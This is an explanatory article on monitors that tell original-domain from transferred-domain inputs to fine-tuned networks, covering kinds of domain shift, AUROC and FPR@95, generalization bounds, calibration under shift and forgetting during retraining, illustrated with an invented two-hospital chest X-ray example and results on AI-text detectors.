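# Domain monitors for fine-tuned neural networks: telling original-domain from transferred-domain inputs, and the problem of domain shift

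## What are the original domain, the transferred domain and the monitor?

A domain monitor is a component that runs beside a neural network, without changing it, and estimates which kind of data each input belongs to. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets from examples. Teams usually start with a network that already does well on one kind of data and train it a little further on another, rather than train one from scratch. In use, the network may receive both kinds of data, as well as inputs that belong to neither. It produces an answer for every input, but the quality of its answers varies between these groups.

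A classifier must pick a label from its fixed list for every input, even when no label fits. Dragan (2020) calls this "forced choice" in *Demonstrating That Dataset Domains Are Largely Linearly Separable in the Feature Space*. The classifier's confidence is not reliably low in such cases. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the classifier gave a digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

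This section and later ones use an invented example with made-up figures. Hospital A trains a network to label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Hospital B then retrains the network lightly on its own chest X-rays. Hospital A's X-rays are the *original domain*, and images from it are *in-domain* samples. Hospital B's X-rays are the *transferred domain*. A knee X-ray sent to the network by mistake is an *outside input*.

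### What a domain is, and how two of them can differ

The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. For the hospitals, this is the probability of meeting a given image together with a given diagnosis. It splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$$

$P(X)$ describes which images arrive, and $P(Y)$ describes how common each diagnosis is. $P(Y|X)$ describes how likely each label is for a given image, and $P(X|Y)$ describes what images of a given diagnosis look like. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label of a given image as random, which allows for labelling errors and for causes of the label that the image does not show.

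Dragan describes a network's domain more loosely, as the classes it can recognise plus the habits of whoever collected the data. In ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, most pictures were taken outdoors and the object is near the centre. On either account, two sets of chest X-rays with the same two labels can be different domains.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between domains by which factor changes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) had already given medical names to roughly the same cases.

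| General name | What changes | Medical name | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs; the rule from input to label stays | Population shift | B's patients are older |
| Label shift | The label frequencies; the look of each class stays | Prevalence shift | 10% of A's images show pneumonia, 30% of B's |
| Conditional shift | The look of a class | Manifestation shift | B's patients arrive later, with more advanced disease |
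| Concept shift | The rule from input to label | Annotation shift | B's radiologists count faint shadows as pneumonia, A's do not |

These cases overlap more than they appear to in the table. Suppose a shadow is four times as common in images of patients with pneumonia as in images of patients without it. At hospital A, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 9, so the shadow raises them to 4 to 9, or 31%. At hospital B, the odds start at 3 to 7 and rise to 12 to 7, or 63%. Only the frequency of the disease differs between the hospitals, but the probability of pneumonia given the image doubles, so label shift also changes $P(Y|X)$. The categories differ in which factor they hold fixed, and a repair can rely on that factor. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, correcting for its frequency is enough. If the hospitals disagree about what counts as pneumonia,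 Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without explicit assumptions about the disagreement, and someone may have to relabel images.

Differences between scanners are hard to classify. Abdelsamea and colleagues mention them under both covariate and conditional shift, while Castro and colleagues give them a fifth category, acquisition shift, in which the anatomy is the same but the machine records it differently. In practice, two hospitals tend to differ in several of these ways at once. Castro and colleagues describe a model that is trained on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients from a 3-tesla magnetic resonance scanner and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. Image quality, patient age and the frequency of tumour types all change together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports a similar criticism from theorists, that assuming only covariate shift or only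 label shift is too narrow for common adaptation tasks.

"Domain shift" here means any difference between the distribution a network was trained on and the one it is used on. Some sources use the term more narrowly. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) reserves it for covariate shift, and Castro and colleagues match it to acquisition shift.

### Three ways to retrain

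Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on new data. In the simplest form, hospital B updates every weight. This gives the network the most freedom to fit B's images, but keeping A's version as well requires storing a second full set of weights.

A second form changes only the last layers. The earlier layers turn an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers summarising the image, and the last layer turns that list into a label. The extreme case is linear probing, which *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (2026) describes as freezing the image encoder and putting a small linear classifier on top. Because the encoder is frozen, a given X-ray yields the same feature vector before and after retraining.

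The third form adds a LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). Take one layer of the network, with a weight matrix $W$ that maps its input $x$ to an output $h$. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$h = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)\,x$$

The matrix names $A$ and $B$ are unrelated to the names of the two hospitals. If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 1,024 columns. Together they hold 16,384 weights, about 1.6% as many as $W$. However, the change $BA$ can act along at most eight independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning can alter $W$ in any way. Hospital B can add $BA$ into $W$, in which case the network runs as fast as before. Or it can store $B$ and $A$ separately, so that removing them restores the layer exactly as hospital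 A left it.

Training fewer weights does not always give a worse result. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites a benchmark on skin-lesion images in which LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning when about 80% or less of the data was available. BitFit, which trains only the constant terms that each layer adds to its sums, came out ahead only below 20%. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise finds no consistent relation across medical imaging between the number of weights updated and the quality of the result. "Lightly retrained" therefore describes how much of the network was free to change, but the network's behaviour may have changed a little or a lot.

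### The monitor's task

The monitor assigns each input to the original domain, the transferred domain, or neither. Gao, Baucom and colleagues (2022) use this setup in *The Enforced Transfer*. Their system passes samples that resemble the original data to a classifier for that data, passes samples that resemble the transferred data to a second classifier, and does not classify anything else.

Their reason for doing so is that where a sample was collected and what it resembles can come apart. Some samples from the new domain look more like the old one. Hospital B might own one ageing scanner of the type that hospital A uses, and its images would then look like A's although B took them. A monitor has only the image and whatever the network computes from it, so resemblance is all it can judge. Gao and colleagues also run a separate test for each domain, and one sample can pass both. A system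 with three verdicts needs some rule for that fourth case. (The ways to compute such a score come in a later section.)

A monitor of this kind cannot detect some differences between domains. Suppose the two hospitals receive identical streams of images and differ only in what their radiologists call pneumonia. These are two domains by the definition above, but nothing in an image indicates which hospital sent it. Label shift alone provides only weak evidence of the domain. If pneumonia appears in 30% of B's images and 10% of A's, even an unmistakable case is only three times as likely to occur among B's images as among A's. Monitors are useful where the images themselves differ because of the scanner, the patients or the subject.

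The monitor decides whether an input comes from the original or the transferred domain. This differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which decides whether an input differs in kind from a chosen reference set, usually all the training data. The retrained network was first trained on chest X-rays from hospital A, so an OOD detector whose reference set covers both hospitals should accept another chest X-ray from A. It would flag the knee image but would not separate A's images from B's.

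The other question is whether the network's answer is right. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a wrong output from a "strange" input, and point out that the true answer is not available while the system is running. A monitor can therefore detect errors only indirectly, for instance by checking the prediction against a second sensor or the network's earlier predictions. In the hospital example, an image's domain is only loosely related to whether the network reads it correctly. The retrained network may miss a faint pneumonia in a typical image from B, and it may read an image from A correctly because the retraining did not erase everything it had learned. It might also handle an image from a third hospital, C, which belongs to neither domain. How often a monitor's verdict about the domain predicts an error is an empirical question, discussed with the monitors' reliability.

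### "In-distribution" means different things in different papers

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution when it has the same joint distribution as the training data. This definition works well for a network with one training set, but a fine-tuned network has had two, and authors differ over which one should define in-distribution data.

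*A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) calls the source data in-domain and everything else OOD, so its "in" is the original domain. Dragan also uses "in-domain" for the data on which the network was first trained. In *Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), by contrast, the network has adapted to the target data, and the method labels samples from the original source domain OOD. Many papers that test monitors on fine-tuned networks also call the fine-tuning data "in-distribution", so their "in" is the transferred domain. Others use the terms to distinguish two collection sites. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection are in-distribution and those from another collection, ChestX-ray14, are out-of-distribution.

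Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that machine learning defines "out-of-distribution" (OOD) ambiguously, so "the monitor detects OOD inputs with 95% accuracy" could describe a monitor that detects inputs showing knees or one that detects inputs from hospital A. To use such a result, a reader has to find out what the network was trained on first, what it was trained on last and which data counted as OOD, and then restate the finding in terms of original, transferred or outside inputs.

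### AUROC and FPR@95

Most monitors produce a score, and two figures commonly summarise how well the score separates two groups of inputs. Suppose a monitor gives higher scores to images that look more like hospital B's, and someone tests it on 20 images from hospital B and 5 from hospital A. Eighteen of the images from B score above 0.80, and the other two score 0.45 and 0.30. The five from A score 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

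AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here an image from B) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (an image from A). There are 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. B's eighteen high-scoring images each outscore all five images from A, which accounts for 90 pairs. The image at 0.45 outscores three of A's images, and the image at 0.30 outscores two. The image from B therefore scores higher in 95 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 95%. Random guessing would give 50%.

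FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of foreign inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the inputs that belong. A lower rate is better. To accept 19 of B's 20 images, the threshold must be 0.45. Two of A's five images score above that, so the FPR@95 is 40%.

The same monitor, on the same 25 images, has an AUROC of 95%, which sounds excellent, and an FPR@95 of 40%, which sounds poor. AUROC averages over all pairs, most of which are easy. FPR@95 depends on the few images from B that look least typical, because the threshold must be low enough to accept nearly all of B's images. It also depends on which hospital's images count as in-distribution. If hospital A's images are the ones to accept, and low scores now mean acceptance, the threshold must admit all five of them, up to 0.60. Only two of B's twenty images are then wrongly accepted,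 so the FPR@95 falls to 10% while the AUROC stays at 95%. Confusion over the term "in-distribution" can therefore change a reported number as well as its meaning.

An AUROC compares two groups, but the monitor has three to tell apart. A monitor that separates knees from chests almost perfectly may do no better than chance between A and B, and a single AUROC over all foreign inputs pooled would hide this. The data can also limit how well any monitor can do. If the two hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia is, 30% against 10%, the best score a monitor could use would be the probability of pneumonia. Even if every image showed its diagnosis beyond doubt, that score would reach an AUROC of only 60%, because in most pairs of patients, one from each hospital, both would have the same diagnosis and the monitor would have to guess.

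## Why does a network lose accuracy on a domain it was not trained for?

Training adjusts a network's weights until the network makes few errors on the training examples. That low error rate carries over to new examples only if they come from the same distribution. Suppose hospital B starts using hospital A's network before retraining it. The weights and the two labels are unchanged, but the network will probably make more mistakes at B than it did at A.

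### Where the extra errors come from

A network trained to detect pneumonia can lower its training error by using any pattern that correlates with the label, even one unrelated to the disease. Suppose hospital A X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, so that traces of the machine in the image predict pneumonia. Hospital B uses portable machines for everyone, so the traces no longer predict pneumonia there, and a network that depends on them will make mistakes. Tamang and colleagues call such patterns spurious features, and warn that networks often learn them while missing features with a causal link to the label.

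A network can also lose accuracy because valid cues it learned in training are missing from the new domain. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. "Hackneyed" is a bad sign in a book review and "defective" is a bad sign in a review of a deep fryer, but "hackneyed" seldom appears in fryer reviews. Many of the signs of displeasure that a classifier learns from book reviews never come up in reviews of kitchenware.

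Detectors of AI-generated text, which classify a passage as written by a person or by a language model, have the same weakness. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) traced detectors' decisions to measurable features of the text and found that the features that best separated the two classes in the training data were also the most susceptible to changes of domain, formatting and text length. This is a correlation, but Borile and Abrate (2025) intervened on a detector, according to the summary in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026). They found neurons in a fine-tuned language model whose activity tracked a text's domain or style instead of its authorship, and suppressed them to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data.

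Some of B's images may also produce feature vectors unlike any that A's images produced. A classifier's last layer splits the space of feature vectors along a decision boundary. The training examples on either side determine where that boundary runs, but in a region without examples, its position depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Two networks could give the same labels to all of A's X-rays but different labels to an image from B. Both could also be very confident, because the last layer's scores grow with distance from the boundary, so a feature vector far from all the training data can receive a probability close to 1. This may be what happened with the digit classifier that labelled pictures of clothing as digits.

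Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, describe a condition that rules this problem out. The condition, called overlap, is that every input that can occur in the new domain can also occur in the training domain. One of the error bounds they review, by Germain and colleagues, includes a penalty for inputs that break this condition, equal to the share of such inputs multiplied by the worst error rate that any available classifier has on them. If 10% of B's images could not have come from A, the penalty can be as much as 10 percentage points, because A's data place no limit on the error rate on those images.

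Class frequencies matter even when each class looks the same in both places. Suppose the shadow from the earlier example appears in 80% of images with pneumonia and 20% of images without, and is the only thing the network can detect.

| Per 100 images | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, shadow | 8 | 24 |
| Pneumonia, no shadow | 2 | 6 |
| No pneumonia, shadow | 18 | 14 |
| No pneumonia, no shadow | 72 | 56 |

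At A, most images with a shadow come from patients without pneumonia, so always answering "no pneumonia" gives the fewest errors, 10 in 100 images. At B, the same rule gives 30 errors in 100, while answering "pneumonia" whenever there is a shadow would give 20. B can easily repair this kind of loss by lowering the probability at which the network answers "pneumonia", without changing the network's features.

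This loss rarely appears on its own in real data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, uses eight image tasks with natural shifts. Class frequencies change in four of them, including one with chest X-rays, but something else also changes in all four, such as the scanner or the patients.

### How large can the loss be?

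Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit for problems with two classes. They call the training domain the source, $S$, and the new domain the target, $T$. Here these are hospitals A and B. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The trained classifier $h$ mislabels a share $\varepsilon_S(h)$ of A's images and a share $\varepsilon_T(h)$ of B's. The aim is to limit $\varepsilon_T(h)$ without using B's labels.

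$H$ is the set of classifiers that training could have produced, for instance every possible setting of one network's weights. To get the $H\Delta H$-divergence, take any two classifiers in $H$ and compare how often they disagree with each other at A and at B. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces, so half of it is simply that gap. It depends only on the inputs, which means that unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. (Training a classifier to tell the two domains apart gives a rough version, and a later section returns to that method.)

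The last term, $\lambda$, belongs to the classifier in $H$ that does best on both domains together. It is the sum of that classifier's two error rates:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

When $\lambda$ is large, no single classifier works at both hospitals, and A's data alone cannot be expected to yield a good one for B. Suppose the hospitals receive identical streams of images, so the divergence is zero, but their radiologists disagree about 10% of the images. Any classifier must be wrong about each disputed image at one hospital or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.10.

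Now suppose that A's network errs on 5% of A's images, that the divergence is 0.40, and that the best joint classifier errs on 1% of images at A and 2% at B. The bound is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.28. The proof follows the same numbers:

- At A, the network and the joint classifier can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5% + 1% = 6% of images.
- Moving to B can raise their rate of disagreement by at most 20 points, to 26%.
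- At B, the network can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint classifier or where the joint classifier is itself wrong, so it errs on at most 26% + 2% = 28% of images.

The inequality allows accuracy to fall from 95% to 72%, but the actual drop may be smaller. The 20 points come from the pair of classifiers in $H$ whose rate of disagreement changes most between the hospitals, and that pair may not include A's network. For example, the pair might disagree about images with portable-machine traces, which A's network and the joint classifier both ignore. If the network and the joint classifier still disagree on no more than 6% of images at B, the network's error there is at most 8%. It could even be below 5%, because the inequality allows the new domain to be easier than the old one.

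The shadow example, with its four possible rules, shows how loose the bound can be. "Always no pneumonia" is wrong on 10% of images at A. The share of images with a shadow rises from 26% at A to 38% at B, so half the divergence is 0.12. The best joint rule has a combined error of 0.40 across A and B. Adding these three terms gives a bound of 0.62, but the actual error at B is 0.30.

With real data there are two further difficulties. Estimating $\lambda$ takes labels from the target domain, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. (For their product reviews they argued that $\lambda$ was small and ignored it.) The other difficulty is the sampling term omitted above. With $m$ unlabelled examples per domain, a confidence level of $1-\delta$ and a class $H$ of complexity $d$, it is

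$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Their data included at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, and their linear classifiers over 1,600 words and word pairs have a complexity $d$ of 1,601. At 95% confidence, the term is about 9.7, although the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews per domain. For neural networks, $d$ grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, which makes the term even larger.

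Breitholtz and Johansson computed four upper bounds on a network's error in a new domain, for one task with handwritten digits and one with chest X-rays. All four exceeded 100%, so they were uninformative. The bounds penalise the distance between the trained weights and a starting guess. Some became informative when they first trained briefly on part of the data, used the resulting weights as the guess, and computed the bound on the rest. But they had also designed both tasks to be favourable. The X-ray source domain included 20% of the collection from which the target images came, which guaranteed overlap between the domains. A hospital has no guarantee of such overlap in practice, and no statistical test on unlabelled images can confirm that the rule from image to label is the same in both domains.

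The bound is more useful for ranking domains than for predicting error. Ben-David and colleagues trained on reviews of other products and tested on clothing reviews. Error on clothing was higher when the source products were more distant by their estimate. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, too high to be a useful forecast of the error. They say that their curves are not numerical proxies for the true error.

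### Measured losses in AI-text detectors

Measuring how much accuracy a network loses on a new domain requires testing it on labelled data from that domain. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, did this for RoBERTa, a language model, after fine-tuning all its weights to detect machine-written text. They report AUROC, with machine-written texts as the positive cases, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of machine-written texts detected when the threshold flags 1% of human texts.

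One experiment tested a detector of machine-written text on MAGE, a benchmark with ten kinds of text and 27 text generators. On MAGE's standard test, which uses familiar kinds of text, the detector had an AUROC of 98.2% and caught 80.1% of machine-written texts. The experimenters then trained it ten times, leaving out a different kind of text each time and testing it on that kind. The generators stayed the same. Average AUROC fell to 93.4% and the average detection rate to 58.8%. The detection rate ranged from 86.6% on posts from a debating forum to 27.4% on a collection of news articles. The 21-point drop in detection rate is approximate because the standard test uses a different sample of texts.

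A harder experiment trained a detector on one benchmark and tested it on the others, so topics and generators could both change. Each cell below shows AUROC, then the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, both in percent.

| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten kinds of text) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five kinds of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 100.0 / 99.9 | 53.3 / 3.4 | 78.5 / 34.0 | 75.2 / 26.2 |
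| MAGE | 93.1 / 52.9 | 98.2 / 80.1 | 71.8 / 3.8 | 78.7 / 24.2 |
| FAID | 94.9 / 83.2 | 55.1 / 3.5 | 99.7 / 92.4 | 82.8 / 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 99.5 / 89.1 | 60.5 / 11.9 | 92.0 / 4.2 | 97.6 / 78.4 |

The detector trained on peer reviews was almost perfect on peer reviews and barely better than guessing on MAGE, but the detector trained on MIRAGE did better on peer reviews than on its own test set. Peer reviews are apparently easy to classify, so the difference between a detector's scores on its own test set and on other data depends on both how far the new data are from the training data and how hard they are for any detector to classify. The MAGE detector also transferred well to HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions. It had never encountered HC3, but it caught 89.6% of the machine-written texts there, compared with 80.1% on MAGE.

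FAID's own test sets help separate the effect of topic from the effect of generator. The detector must label each text as human, machine or mixed, and the training texts are student theses and paper abstracts. A RoBERTa detector labelled 93.7% of texts correctly on familiar topics and generators, 92.7% with new generators, 72.7% with a new kind of text (English-exam essays), and 67.7% with both changes. Most of the loss on this benchmark came from the change in the kind of text.

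Adding training data from other sources did not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three pooled benchmarks and tested them on the fourth. On FAID, the best pooled detector had an AUROC of 82.8%, below the 92.0% of the detector trained on MIRAGE alone. They ran the transfer experiments with a single random seed, so small differences between results mean little, but a fall from 99.9% to 3.4% is very unlikely to be noise.

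Which domains are difficult also seems to depend on the detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) tested classifiers built on linguistic features, using kinds of text and generators that were both absent from training. The average F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms, ranged from 81.1% on scientific texts (SciGen) down to 43.3% on SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages. In the MAGE experiment, SQuAD was one of the easier held-out domains, with an AUROC of 97.5%. The designs differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), which found that shifts in features such as pronoun use and verb tense predicted how much a detector's performance would drop, and that the features that mattered varied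 between detectors.

### Confidence can fail along with accuracy

In the table, the detector trained on MIRAGE has an AUROC of 92.0% on FAID but catches only 4.2% of machine-written texts. Both figures can be true because the detection rate, like FPR@95, depends on a few extreme cases, here the human texts with the highest scores. If slightly more than 1% of human texts score above nearly every machine-written one, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of almost all machine-written texts.

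Shen and colleagues found many such high scores when they pooled the ten held-out domains of MAGE. The detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts a machine probability of at least 95%. Of all its probabilities, 99.4% were either at least 95% or at most 5%, and 69% of these confident predictions were correct. Nearly all of the confident mistakes were human texts labelled as machine-written. The 1% false-alarm rate in the table assumes a threshold set with human texts from the new domain. With a threshold fixed at 95% beforehand, the detector would have wrongly labelled 60% of the human texts as machine-written.

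A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. For the confident predictions on MAGE, the gap was at least 95 − 69 = 26 percentage points. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a paper on calibration methods, reports that a classifier of digit images had an ECE of 1.54% on the source collections and 16.2% on a new one.

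Hendrycks and colleagues found that models are better calibrated when they are pretrained, meaning first trained on a large general collection. Mohta and Raffel (2021) found in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models* that this benefit shrinks when the pretraining and fine-tuning domains differ. So pretraining on everyday photographs should improve the calibration of an X-ray classifier less than that of a classifier of other photographs.

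Later studies mostly show that pretraining helps but does not solve the problem. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models across their eight tasks, which include mammograms and tissue slides as well as chest X-rays. Models that started from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, but still improved significantly with further correction. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes of a known class that were missing from their training data. Pretraining reduced the resulting calibration gap from 19.2 to 12.8 points. The pretrained model lost about as much accuracy as the model without pretraining, but its confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2.

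Pretraining on closely related data does not always help either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and aerial images under cloud, noise and blur. Models pretrained on satellite and aerial images were more prone to confident errors than models pretrained on ordinary photographs. One possible reason is that their pretraining favours features that stay the same when the image degrades, so the network's internal signals barely change. The evidence is correlational, however, and one model with such features was the least overconfident of all.

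Confidence can also be too low on a new domain. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that uses camera images to estimate the probability that a robot completed its task. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.032 on a familiar robot to 0.148 in unseen domains, where its estimates were often below the actual success rate. A fixed rule such as "subtract 20 points from the confidence at hospital B" could therefore make calibration worse.

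The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two classes and a score difference of 4, the network's confidence is 98%. Dividing by 2 lowers it to 88% without changing the answer. The constant comes from labelled validation data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across domains, points out that this assumes the validation data has the same distribution as the data in use. According to the survey, calibration can deteriorate even after a method has aligned the features of two domains.

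Roschewitz and colleagues partly worked around the lack of data from the new domain by adding unrelated pictures of textures to the validation set, about a tenth as many as the images it already held. This improved the calibration of single models under shift, even for medical images that look nothing like textures, but on several tasks it made calibration worse on the original domain. A hospital that receives images from both domains may therefore have to choose which domain to calibrate its confidence scores for, unless it can tell the images apart and correct the scores for each domain separately.

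## What does light retraining gain on the new domain and lose on the old one?

Retraining at hospital B usually makes the network more accurate on B's X-rays and less accurate on A's. This loss of accuracy on the original domain from training on the transferred one is called forgetting. It happens because the network uses the same weights for images from both hospitals, and retraining at B adjusts those weights to reduce errors only on B's images.

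### How a correction at hospital B changes answers at hospital A

Training repeats one small step many times. It takes a few labelled images, works out how the error on them would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Consider a tiny network that checks an X-ray for a shadow and for traces of a portable machine, and then adds up a score:

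$$\text{score} = 2.5 \times \text{shadow} + 3 \times \text{trace} - 2$$

Each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a positive score means "pneumonia". The rule works at hospital A, but at hospital B every patient gets the portable machine, so a healthy patient scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the model wrongly predicts pneumonia with 73% probability.

A training step on this image lowers each weight by the error (the predicted probability of 0.73 minus the correct value of 0) times the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 1, the trace weight falls from 3 to 2.27 and the constant from −2 to −2.73. The shadow weight stays the same because the image has no shadow. The healthy patient now scores −0.46, which is correct. But an image from A with a shadow and no machine traces falls from 0.5 to −0.23, so the network misses a pneumonia that it used to detect. This happens because the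 two images share the constant term, even though B's image contained no evidence against that diagnosis. In a deep network, they share nearly every weight.

The same reasoning works for any network. Let $L_A$ be the average error on A's images, $\theta$ the weights, $g_A$ and $g_B$ the gradients (directions of steepest increase) of the error at each hospital, $\eta$ the step size and $H_A$ the curvature of $L_A$. After one step on B's images, the error at A is approximately

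$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) \approx L_A(\theta) - \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_B^{\top} H_A\, g_B$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the middle term lowers the error at A, so training on B's images helps at A too. But A's network has already finished training, so $g_A$ and the middle term are both close to zero. The remaining curvature term cannot be negative near a minimum. Small changes to the weights therefore raise the error at A very little at first, and the increase then grows with roughly the square of the distance moved. The increase also depends on the direction of the change, since some weights can change a lot without affecting the network's results on any of A's images.

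How far the features move depends partly on the new data. In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas retrained three image networks on animals, on indoor and outdoor scenes, and on fruit against a white background. After each pass through the data, they compared the features with the original ones. They conclude that when the new domain is unlike the old one, features move away from the originals even in the early passes. However, for fruit, their example of a dissimilar domain, they used a learning rate ten times as high as for the other two, and this alone would make the features move further.

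### Why a new output layer can damage good features

Suppose hospital B wants three labels instead of two. A's output layer no longer fits, so B has to replace it, and the new layer usually starts with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues argued in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuning with a random output layer can harm the layers before it.

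For one label, let $f$ be an image's feature vector, $w$ the output weights, $p$ the network's probability for the label, and $y$ the correct value, 1 or 0. The gradient that reaches the features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = (p - y)\,w$$

At the start, $w$ is random, so this gradient pushes the features in a direction unrelated to the disease. The error $p - y$ is also large, because a random layer's predictions are no better than chance. The earlier layers therefore receive some of their largest updates while the gradient is least informative about the disease.

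The damage is uneven because training moves the features of B's images, while images unlike B's may keep nearly the same features. The output layer adjusts to the moved features and no longer fits those that barely changed. *Domain-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Ha, Jung and Lee, 2023) summarises the evidence that retraining the whole network generally beats linear probing (training only the output layer) on data like the new training data, but does worse on data from elsewhere.

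As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues proposed training only the output layer first, and then all layers with a small learning rate. By the second stage, $p - y$ is small for most images and $w$ points in a useful direction, so the features need to change less.

Ha and colleagues object that the first stage fits the output layer to features that have not yet adapted to the new domain, and that the small learning rate then leaves the layer almost unchanged. Their method trains the whole network at once but starts the output weights at zero. With $w = 0$, the gradient that reaches the features, $(p-y)\,w$, is zero, so the features do not change in the first step. The output layer's gradient, $(p-y)\,f$, is not zero, so that layer starts learning immediately. The features and the output layer also have separate learning rates.

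Besides updating the weights, retraining on images from the new domain, B, changes the output of batch normalisation, a type of layer in many image networks that subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training, the layer computes both from the current batch of images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on images from the original domain, A, and a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4 on B's. A feature value of 18 becomes (18 − 10)/2 = 4 with A's statistics and (18 − 14)/4 = 1 with B's. The first batch from B therefore changes what the later layers receive before any weight has been updated.

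The layer also has a trainable multiplier $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. Ha and colleagues compute B's means $\mu_B$ and standard deviations $\sigma_B$ in advance and adjust these two values to cancel the change:

$$\gamma_B = \gamma_A\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}, \qquad \beta_B = \beta_A + \gamma_A\,\frac{\mu_B - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

If $\gamma_A = 1$ and $\beta_A = 0$, the new values are both 2, and the image gives 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 as before. Training then starts from a network that behaves like the old one but already has B's statistics.

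When they retrained a network on satellite images, its features stayed closer to the originals than under ordinary fine-tuning or the two-stage method. They also report higher accuracy, both on the new domain and on data from elsewhere. To test on data from elsewhere, they retrained, for instance, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on two other collections with almost the same classes. This is like retraining on hospital B and testing on hospital C, so it doesn't measure how much the network forgets about hospital A, the original domain.

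### Retraining the output layers, the last layers or the whole network

If B retrains only the output layer and keeps a copy of A's original output layer, it can undo all forgetting by switching back to that copy, because the features have not changed. However, accuracy at B may be lower. A study of peach leaves compares this option with two deeper forms of retraining.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) trained 14 image networks on 1,366 leaves from public photographs, with six labels such as "healthy", "mite presence" and "bacterial spot". They then collected 180 leaf images in a commercial orchard in Spain, where only four of the six conditions occurred. They set aside about a fifth of these images for testing and retrained each network on the rest for 15 passes. Their main measure is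 macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

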